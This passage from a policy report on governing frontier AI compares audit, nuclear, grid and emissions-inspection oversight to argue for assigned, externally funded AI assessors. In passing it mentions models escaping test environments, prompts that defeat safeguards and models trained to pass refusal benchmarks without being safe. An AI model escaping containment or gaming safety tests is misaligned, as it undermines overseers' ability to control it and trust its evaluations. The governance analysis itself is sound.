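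The change to inspections may have the greatest effect on audits. Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on a firm's system of quality control and spend less time on individual audits. This could help the PCAOB find the cause of repeated mistakes instead of listing them one at a time. A new standard will require firms to evaluate their own systems and report to the PCAOB each year, and is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate those systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the standard on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

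Peer review also concentrated on quality control systems, and Andersen's system passed. The new inspections will still differ from peer review because government-appointed inspectors will carry them out and can open any file. But they will protect investors only if the inspectors keep opening many files, including some they choose at random.

### Does Enron discredit self-regulation for AI?

Enron's collapse seems to be a simple argument against self-regulation for AI. Accountants had a professional code, a century of experience and a distinguished oversight board, yet they kept giving one another passing reviews until Enron's bankruptcy, then the largest in US history. AI laboratories have less experience and are under more pressure to move quickly.

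Supporters of a supervised SRO can reply that the accountants' system is the wrong comparison. It was voluntary and had no statutory basis, and its overseer, the Public Oversight Board, could not demand documents or count on funding. FINRA has none of these weaknesses. The Board blamed its failure on a lack of money and cooperation, and when it dissolved it still believed in self-regulation as one part of a larger system.

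The reply is right about legal powers, but it gives too much weight to supervision. Peer review was already supervised, since the Oversight Board's staff sat in on Andersen's review and the SEC could read the files. The NASD had both a statute and a powerful federal supervisor in the 1990s, and it still let its dealers overcharge investors. Both systems needed legal powers and people willing to use them.

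The Enron case therefore counts most against the laboratories' planned Standards Authority, which would also lack a statute. If its founders funded it, they could withdraw their money, as the accountants did in May 2000. The case counts less against Thomas's design, which makes membership compulsory and is funded by companies that sell computing power. Even under that design, the agency would need the right to examine any model or document, including one involved in a lawsuit.

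### Who would inspect the AI assessors?

The PCAOB checks the private firms that audit companies, and AI may need a similar body to check the firms that assess developers. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the White House Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence means. Desai's company sells AI assessments and might gain from rules that kept out less established rivals, but her description of the gap is accurate. The accountants' institute has already entered this market, recently joining a company called AIUC in a service that combines a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

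The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department part of the PCAOB's role by having it license assessors. Inspections like the PCAOB's would also let officials read an assessor's notes and interview the people who ran the tests, so they could catch careless work before a model does harm.

The department should also have access to the model. PCAOB inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, so they often can't tell whether a badly audited set of accounts is wrong. If an overseer of AI assessors had the same limits, it could confirm that an assessor had carefully documented its tests without learning that the tests had missed a dangerous ability. Repeating a sample of the tests, as in Medicare's validation surveys, would help the overseer find what assessors missed.

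The ban on consulting for audit clients would transfer easily to AI assessors. An assessor that helped a developer design its safeguards would be judging its own work. Congress could forbid the combination before any assessor had built a business on it, which would be easier than breaking up an established one as it had to do with the accountants.

A levy on developers could fund an AI overseer, but the PCAOB's experience shows that independent income isn't enough if an agency sets the budget every year. By statute, PCAOB staff pay should be comparable to private-sector pay, yet the SEC could still halve the chairman's salary in a single budget. If Congress wanted an AI overseer to compete with developers for experts, it would have to write a minimum budget into the law.

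## What do nuclear power and the electricity grid add?

American nuclear plants inspect one another, much as the accountants did, but their system has a far better reputation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private nonprofit that the plants' owners created and run, organizes the inspections. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the power grid. Nuclear power and the grid both face rare, severe accidents in which one company's mistake harms the whole industry, so they resemble frontier AI more than stockbroking or hospital care does.

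### Three Mile Island and shared fate

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards, but warned that obeying regulations would not guarantee safety, and told the industry to police itself as well. The owners of the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

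In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees attributes the change after the accident to the companies' dependence on one another. Each had previously run its plants independently, but they now faced what he called "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities", because another meltdown anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. They also hoped to avoid stricter federal regulation.

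This shared fate was partly financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of federal nuclear regulators, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so quickly. But the companies kept to themselves before 1979 even though the act was already in force, so it can't be the whole explanation.

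### How INPO inspects and rates a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team analyzed the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, then wrote its report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant corrected its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage people to tick boxes.

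INPO made the system more flexible in 2021, according to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Visits by large teams now alternate with smaller ones, which can involve as few as four people if the plant's performance data look good. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million and comes mainly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has.

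INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the members' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. In 2011, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

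The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, covers damage to the plants and charges less for those with top grades. It requires its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had ever left. Members of a mutual insurer bear one another's losses, so they have much the same reason to want strict inspections as the fire insurers who funded UL.

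On paper, INPO's governance looks worse than FINRA's. Its board consists of its chief executive and those of its member companies, and the outsiders on its advisory council can only advise. But Rees found that the board rarely overruled the staff. Shared fate is a plausible reason, since a chief executive who protected a careless plant would put his own plant at risk.

### The regulator behind INPO

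INPO can suspend a member, but it has no legal authority over a reactor. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants.

The case that made INPO's reputation required both peer pressure and the government's power to shut down a reactor. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the plant was still running more than two years later, when the NRC ordered it to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

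GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) examined whether the NRC had come to depend on INPO. It found no evidence that INPO's evaluations were replacing NRC inspections at the time. But the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's notices, unlike the NRC's, were not public, so these decisions kept information from the public.

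INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make plant staff less candid and encourage companies to aim for the legal minimum. In 1985, a review commissioned by the industry had recommended naming the best plants and those needing special attention, and the industry rejected only that recommendation. NRC inspectors must read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but they may not take copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of any violation that a plant's owner fails to report. This arrangement protects candor while keeping the government informed, but people who live near a poorly rated plant have no way to learn of its rating.

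### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in its lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure cooling water.

The corrosion had probably developed over several years, during which INPO and the NRC both inspected the plant. Visible signs included acid deposits on the lid and rust-clogged air filters that needed replacing unusually often, but the plant's performance figures looked good. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering a shutdown to check for cracks, then let the plant run until February. The owner, FirstEnergy, had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

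FirstEnergy's deception partly excuses the NRC, but it excuses INPO less, because INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators with free access to the site. Every other nuclear company had a strong interest in discovering the corrosion, but that didn't help because nobody connected the clogged filters with the leaking lid. INPO's newer practice of sending fewer people to plants with good data would be risky if another plant hid its problems as effectively as Davis-Besse did.

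INPO began special reviews of this kind of corrosion in 2003 and published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004. At a Senate hearing that year, the NRC's chairman resisted setting rules on safety culture. He said the agency shouldn't manage the plants, and he mentioned INPO's work on the subject. The government thus left more to INPO soon after its failure.

In 1984, NRC inspectors examined management controls at Davis-Besse but did not foresee that the system supplying cooling water would break down the following year. The NRC drew a more useful lesson from this earlier failure and replaced those inspections with detailed checks of the equipment itself. The PCAOB is now moving in the opposite direction by concentrating on audit firms' quality control systems.

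### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors have run much more reliably since the 1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation doses for workers. The typical plant now produces more than 93 percent of the electricity it could. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category* (Davies, 2026) reported that the NRC had put only five reactors in the second-best of its five categories for 2025. That assessment is independent of INPO, though it uses some data that INPO collects.

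These improvements came after INPO's founding, but the accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper from the industry's lobby group, credits the companies, the NRC and INPO together. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gave most of the credit to plant staff. Owners also earn more when a reactor runs without interruption, so they had reasons to improve even without inspectors.

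Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The best evidence for its influence comes from individual cases such as Peach Bottom. There is also some evidence of its limits. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO admits that its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

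### The 2003 blackout

The power grid relied on voluntary rules for much longer. The industry founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast, to write standards for keeping the grid stable. Companies were supposed to follow them, but NERC couldn't punish those that didn't.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout started in Ohio with FirstEnergy, the company that owned Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its power lines, and three major lines sagged into them and failed. A software fault had disabled the control room's alarms, so the operators didn't understand what was happening for more than an hour. By then the failure was about to spread far beyond FirstEnergy's customers. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC couldn't fine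 it for the violations.

Congress made the standards binding in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, chose NERC to write and enforce them in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout. Electricity customers pay for NERC through their bills. The companies that must follow a standard usually vote on it before NERC's independent trustees decide whether to adopt it.

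FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order a new one, but unlike the SEC it can't write one itself. The statute lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders, so Thomas goes too far in saying that FERC can't punish an inadequate response. But even if that action succeeded, FERC would still have to wait for NERC to write a better standard.

NERC and its six regional bodies inspect companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review. FERC can also impose penalties itself. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum penalty from $1 million per violation per day to more than $1.5 million. In 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, but withheld the company's name to avoid helping attackers.

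### Fast and slow standards

NERC can write standards quickly when it has to. In April 2013, gunmen damaged a large electrical substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

Rules for cold weather took far longer. In February 2011, power plants froze in Texas and neighboring states, causing rolling blackouts. The industry responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later, another winter storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first binding cold-weather standards in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. Protecting hundreds of power plants from cold was a bigger and more expensive task than securing the small number of important sites covered by the security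 standard. But NERC also had no order or deadline after the 2011 blackouts, and companies had little reason to vote for the expense.

It's even harder to tell whether binding standards have prevented blackouts. The United States hasn't had another on the scale of the 2003 blackout, but the previous comparable one in the Northeast was in 1965, so two decades without one could easily be luck. Companies also improved their software and monitoring equipment over the same period. NERC can more easily measure narrower outcomes, such as how often trees bring down major lines, but it still can't observe what would have happened under voluntary rules.

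### Do AI developers share a fate?

AI companies already have some reason to fear one another's mistakes, since the White House turned its attention to OpenAI soon after the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. A catastrophe involving any company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them.

AI developers are tied together financially much less than nuclear operators are. They have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so one company's accident doesn't automatically cost its competitors money. Congress could require every frontier developer to contribute to a compensation fund after a catastrophe. That would give developers a reason to report a reckless rival, and it would help victims whose claims exceeded what the responsible company could pay. But the contributions would have to be large enough to matter, and a careless company might take more risks if others shared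 the cost.

Nuclear companies can also be open with one another because they mostly don't compete to sell new products. A plant in Georgia rarely loses customers when one in Illinois learns to refuel faster. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage. That rule would be far harder to keep in AI if an inspector on loan from one laboratory saw another's unreleased model. The oil spill commission had the same worry about drilling companies, which also feared that cooperating on safety would expose them to antitrust claims.

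Engineers also understood the physics of reactors well when INPO started. They could agree that emergency shutdowns were a bad sign and count them. AI developers have no comparable measure of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. They could start building one by telling a common body about near misses, such as a model that escaped its test environment or a safeguard that failed unexpectedly. A report of this kind about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 would have been valuable. The body could share the technical cause without naming the company, as INPO does, while the government received the full account.

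## Should there be one overseer or several competing certifiers?

INPO has no rival in American nuclear power, nor does NERC on the electric grid. The FRONTIER Act would instead license several AI assessors and let each of the largest developers hire the one it prefers. Studies of other inspection markets suggest that the danger in this plan is letting developers choose their own assessor. Having several assessors can work well if someone other than the developer picks them, pays them and checks their results.

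### The case for several certifiers

Competition between certifiers should hold down costs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that regulation tends to grow more complex and expensive over time, and that competing certifiers have a reason to resist this. Several certifiers can also try different approaches. One might use AI agents to monitor a developer's systems continuously, while another specializes in open-weight models, which need different safeguards. If an approach fails, it affects only the developers that certifier oversees.

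A market can also add inspectors quickly. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that private auditors will expand as demand rises and develop a wider variety of skills. That would help avoid a shortage like the one Europe's medical device rules caused.

Finally, if the only certifier loses its best staff to an AI laboratory or suffers a data breach, every developer has to wait. A government with several certifiers can suspend one and send its clients to the others, which OSHA could never really do with UL.

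### The case for one body

A developer can't look for a more lenient certifier if there is only one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that companies "opinion-shop" for lax evaluations, which can make audits less and less rigorous as auditors compete for work. A developer can also look for an evaluator who will accept a narrow assignment. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a limited scope, tests what it promised to and issues a favorable report. Every statement in the report could be true even though nobody had examined the main danger.

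A single body also sees every developer's failures. If it finds a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards, it can test the other companies' models with it the next day. Competing certifiers have a commercial reason to keep such discoveries to themselves. A single body also reduces the risk of theft, because each additional assessor with access to a model's weights is another target.

A single overseer would apply one set of rules, but competing certifiers won't unless the law makes them. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, complained that California's SB 813, as amended in August, set so few minimum qualifications for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that their expertise and methods could vary substantially. The group opposed the bill for other reasons too, but this variation is a real danger because a customer or a court may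 trust every state-approved assessor equally.

### Five chances to pass

Suppose each of five certifiers passes an unsafe system 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject the system is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A developer free to try all five therefore gets a certificate about 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if there were only one certifier with the same error rate.

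Real certifiers would make some of the same mistakes because they share training, tests and assumptions. If all five always reached the same verdict, shopping would be pointless and the developer's chance would stay at 10 percent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of unsafe systems have a hazard that no certifier tests for, and that the certifiers' other mistakes are independent. If each certifier still passes 10 percent of unsafe systems, a developer who tries all five has a 28 percent chance of getting an unsafe system certified. Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of shopping, but they also make a second certifier less likely to catch what the first missed.

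A law could also make developers disclose their failed attempts, as the EU's medical device rules do. If each later certifier then looks harder and halves its error rate, the developer succeeds 27 percent of the time. If a rejection instead sends the system to the government for a final decision, and the government errs as often as the certifiers, the developer succeeds 19 percent of the time.

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe system gets approval |
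|---|---|
| One certifier, one attempt | 10% |
| Five certifiers with independent mistakes; the developer may try them all | 41% |
| The same, but half of each certifier's mistakes are common to all five | 28% |
| The same, but all five always agree | 10% |
| Independent mistakes; after a disclosed rejection, later certifiers err half as often | 27% |
| Independent mistakes; the government decides after the first rejection | 19% |
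| Independent mistakes; the developer needs approval from any two of the five | 8% |

The last row shows that several certifiers can be safer than one, even when developers shop around among them. Requiring two approvals would also rarely block a safe system. If each certifier wrongly rejected 10 percent of safe systems, fewer than one in a thousand safe systems would fail to get two approvals from the five. But every system would need at least two full assessments, and there may not be enough assessors.

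These calculations also assume that the developer knows nothing about the certifiers. Suppose one of the five passes 40 percent of unsafe systems and the other four pass 2.5 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but a developer that knows their reputations will apply to the lenient one first. An unsafe system will then be certified on the first attempt 40 percent of the time, with no rejections to disclose.

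### Regulatory markets

The most developed argument for competition comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose company would be among those regulated. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value. Their model, which they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), divides the work as follows:

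1. The government sets an outcome that it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company covered by the law must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch later.
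4. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the license of any regulator that falls short.

The private regulators write the detailed requirements and can collect fines. They are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, since the license fixes the level of safety they must achieve. Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that the prospect of profit will attract investment in new ways to regulate, such as software that tests a bank's AI automatically. They doubt that public agencies would ever take the risks needed to invent such tools.

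The model could also help when countries want different rules. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for bias, some by auditing training data, some by testing outputs and one by using human juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company can hire one regulator and sell in every country that has licensed that regulator, even if those countries haven't agreed on a common rule. This is safer than the reciprocity Google proposed, because each country decides which private regulators to trust.

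#### Can the government measure the outcome?

The scheme works only if the government can see which regulators' clients have the most accidents, so that lenient regulators lose their licenses. Otherwise, regulators will compete to give their clients what they want, which may be an easy inspection.

Measuring outcomes is realistic for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count. For banks, the government could check a random sample of transactions for money laundering. But the worst outcomes of frontier AI are rare or have never happened. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a lax rival's clients have a 5 percent chance. The lax regulator would have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with about 90 percent for the careful one. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak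 evidence of which regulator deserved its license, and by then the models would have changed many times.

Hadfield and Clark's own example for frontier models shows the difficulty. Their outcome is "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make biological weapons, even when skilled people attack its safeguards. A government panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and which attacks are good enough to use. That is a sensible way to license an assessor, but the panel would be judging the assessor's methods rather than an outcome. Private regulators are to be hired because technical expertise is scarce, and the panel would need much of that same expertise.

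Governments can use measures that are easier to test, but these may have little to do with the risk of catastrophe. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Each set must contain at least 500 questions. Any competent tester can check the result, but a developer can train its model to refuse that kind of question without making it safe against a clever attacker.

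#### Are there enough companies?

Hadfield and Clark admit that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Each regulator needs several clients and must risk losing some of them to a better rival. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would serve only the largest developers, so losing one client could cost an assessor half of its income. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market, which would keep one regulator from dominating but make each of them even more dependent on a few clients.

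Qualified regulators may be just as scarce. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of SB 813, reported that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, expected only a handful of organizations, including itself, to have the necessary expertise.

#### Would the government revoke a license?

Hadfield and Clark say that their model works only if governments are willing to punish private regulators. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after federal oversight of the company's safety work was badly underfunded. Private regulators leave officials with fewer organizations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but officials still need money and expertise to do so.

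Ball would make developers share the job of policing their certifying body, since every member would lose its liability shield if the body were decertified. But this threat may weaken as a lax body grows. If most leading developers joined the same one, officials would hesitate to strip them all of protection at once, and each developer might feel safer there than in a stricter body with few members.

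Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to expose rivals that cheat. This could happen, but car inspections suggest that competitors are at least as likely to copy the cheating.

### Car inspections

Many American states require drivers to have their cars' emissions tested. Pierce and Snyder's survey in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* found that 27 states licensed multiple private firms to do the tests, 11 ran their own test stations, one did both, and one licensed a private monopoly.

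Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28,001,355 vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 private stations in New York State. Most of the stations also repair cars. The state fixes the price of a test, so a station can't attract customers by charging less, but it can keep them by passing their cars. Those customers' repairs and servicing may be worth far more to the station than the test.

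Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Leniency rose with the number of competitors, up to about six. New stations, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition. Competition also reduced the number of strict stations.

The study was not an experiment, and areas with many stations may have different cars from areas with few. But leniency rose only when the nearby stations could take customers away. The effect was also stronger for cars whose results were easier to fake. In 2004 New York began testing cars from model year 1996 onward by reading their onboard computers. Older cars still had a tailpipe test, which a dishonest mechanic can pass by testing a cleaner car instead. Differences between neighborhoods would not easily explain both patterns.

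Price competition may do little to stop AI assessors from competing on leniency, because a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will probably care much more about releasing it on time than about the assessor's fee. The tailpipe results suggest that giving assessors less discretion would partly solve this problem. That is possible for a standard test of how well a model resists known attacks, but much harder for a judgment about whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

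Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that inspectors in Chile began to misreport results as soon as they had competitors. Giving each market to a single firm lowered approval rates and permanently reduced emissions. Firms still competed in advance for the right to be that inspector, and service quality did not suffer. The April 2026 draft argues that only a single firm per market can solve the problem, which would make even a second inspector harmful.

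*Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), a master's thesis on the same Chilean inspections, also found that competition made enforcement laxer, though it shortened inspection times. Inspection firms that learned to distort their results under competition went on to do so in other markets. If a government lets companies shop for assessors at first and forbids it later, the assessors may therefore have already learned to distort their results.

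### The credit rating agencies

A market with only a few large certifiers can still be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the business of rating how likely bonds were to be repaid. The banks that issued bonds backed by home loans chose the agencies and paid them. Many of these bonds received the highest rating, then lost much of their value when homeowners stopped paying.

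The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as underestimating how far house prices could fall across the country at once. But there is evidence that their incentives mattered too. The entry of a third agency gave issuers another place to seek a rating, and a study by Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that it raised ratings and made them less accurate.

Other evidence comes from two studies cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a paper mainly about pollution audits. The first compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The second found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately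 than the team that dealt with new business. The agency therefore had people who could make better judgments, but they didn't assign the ratings that issuers paid for.

Hadfield and Clark blame weak accountability, since the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their mistakes and the government did not formally oversee them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required issuers to pay the agencies up front. An agency that already has its fee loses less by giving a poor rating. But paying in advance doesn't stop issuers from shopping for ratings, because they can still take their next bond to another agency.

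### What goes wrong with a monopoly

A single certifier can't attract clients from rivals by being lenient, but it also has little reason to work quickly. If several developers finish models in the same month, they all join the same queue. The certifier won't lose clients by making them wait, and it may ask for tests of little value because the delay doesn't hurt it.

A single certifier also leaves developers and the government without an alternative. A developer that gets a bad decision can appeal but can't ask another certifier for a second opinion. The government can't dismiss the only organization able to do the work, a problem Medicare had with the Joint Commission. A monopoly can still be lenient, because a developer that wants an easy inspection has only one organization to win over, and the certifier's staff may hope for jobs at the laboratories they inspect.

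The greatest danger for AI is probably a flaw that assessors miss in every model. Suppose five developers release models with the same flaw, and an assessor has a 10 percent chance of missing it. A monopoly assessor that uses the same method on all five models could miss the flaw in every one, so the chance that nobody finds it is still 10 percent. If five assessors with independent methods each examine one model, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Real assessors wouldn't be fully independent, so the advantage would be smaller. They would also have to report their findings to a common supervisor, or the discovery might protect only one developer's customers.

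Variety among certifiers is valuable when the government assigns them, because the strictest one can warn everyone about a danger. When developers choose their own certifier, they have a reason to avoid the strictest one, so variety is harmful.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a government can keep several auditors and still get honest reports comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the state could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reporting.

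These safeguards did not work. Control plants in the experiment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings. Before the study began, officials, auditors and plant owners had all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

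The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
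- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also made secret checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' accuracy under the two systems.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors, because several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when the researchers had assigned it.

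Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest reductions. Few studies of inspection measure a reform's effect on the public.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses improved reporting in the second year. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and an assigned auditor will skip the tests if the fee doesn't cover them.

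These results may not carry over to AI. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and plants might have found ways around a permanent system. The researchers raised the central fund themselves, so the plants had little reason to fight over the cost. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, since a second engineer can take the same reading at the same outlet. But AI certifiers would face much the same temptation to please their clients, and the improvement was large enough to make assigning certifiers and paying them from outside funds the most promising remedies.

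### Designs for AI assessors

Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's licensing system but take the choice of assessor away from developers. The Commerce Department would pick an assessor at random from those with the right skills and no ties to the company. A developer might reasonably object to an assessor that had worked closely with a rival, so the law could let it reject one assignment if it published its reasons. But with only three or four assessors, even one rejection would let a developer avoid the strictest one.

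Paying certifiers from pooled fees would complete their separation from the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that AI assessors currently depend on philanthropy and on payments from those companies. It lists alternatives, including a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and payment by insurers or large business customers, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well they work. For catastrophic risks, a fund is a better choice than insurers, which have little data on such risks. The fund must pay enough for careful work; in Gujarat, the flat fee was nearly double what the other plants paid.

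Rotation is a weaker remedy, since Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented false reports. A new auditor who wants future work from other clients still has a reason to be known as lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites strong evidence that familiarity leads auditors to favor their clients, but notes that auditors learn more about a company over time. Rotation becomes more useful with random assignment, because the developer can't choose a friendly successor. Terms of two or three years could give an AI assessor time to understand a laboratory before another took over.

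If a common standard has all assessors use the same tests, they will all miss the same hazards. The government could require a minimum set of tests and have each assessor add secret tests of its own. Assessors would share the results with the supervisor, which could add the best secret tests to the minimum once developers had learned about them.

The supervisor would still need to check the assessors' work. As well as repeating a sample of tests, it could secretly plant a weakness in a copy of a model and see whether the assessor reported it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical model by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. The Australian drug company manager who slipped weak samples into his own laboratory's tests had the same idea. Counting how many planted flaws an assessor reports would give the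 government part of the measurement that regulatory markets need, but it would measure the assessor's skill only at finding the kinds of flaw that officials know how to plant.

If there are too few assessors for random assignment, Congress could adapt the Chilean approach by dividing the work by hazard. One organization would test every model for help with biological weapons, another for help with cyberattacks, and a third would test whether developers could keep control of their models. Each would have an exclusive contract for a few years, so developers couldn't shop among them, but the government would still have several experienced bidders when a contract ended. Some dangers would fall between the specialties, so the supervisor would need authority to assign those.

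## Can US law give a private body power over AI developers?

Congress can probably give a private body binding power over AI developers, as long as a federal agency controls the body's rules and penalties. A dispute over horse racing that has reached the Supreme Court concerns how much control the Constitution requires. Without Congress, the president could create little more than a voluntary scheme.

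### What the president could do alone

The Treasury's plan would have an AI regulator report to the SEC, but the SEC's existing powers wouldn't make that regulator's rules binding. The Exchange Act covers securities exchanges and associations of brokers and dealers. OpenAI doesn't need a broker's license to release a model, so the SROs that the SEC now supervises couldn't enforce rules on it by threatening to revoke one.

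Courts would probably stop an agency from stretching an old law to fill this gap. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must very clearly authorize an agency to claim power over matters of vast economic and political importance. Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC’s UDAP Rulemaking Authority* lists four government programs that the Supreme Court has blocked on this ground since 2021, including an OSHA rule requiring workers to be vaccinated against Covid or tested for it.

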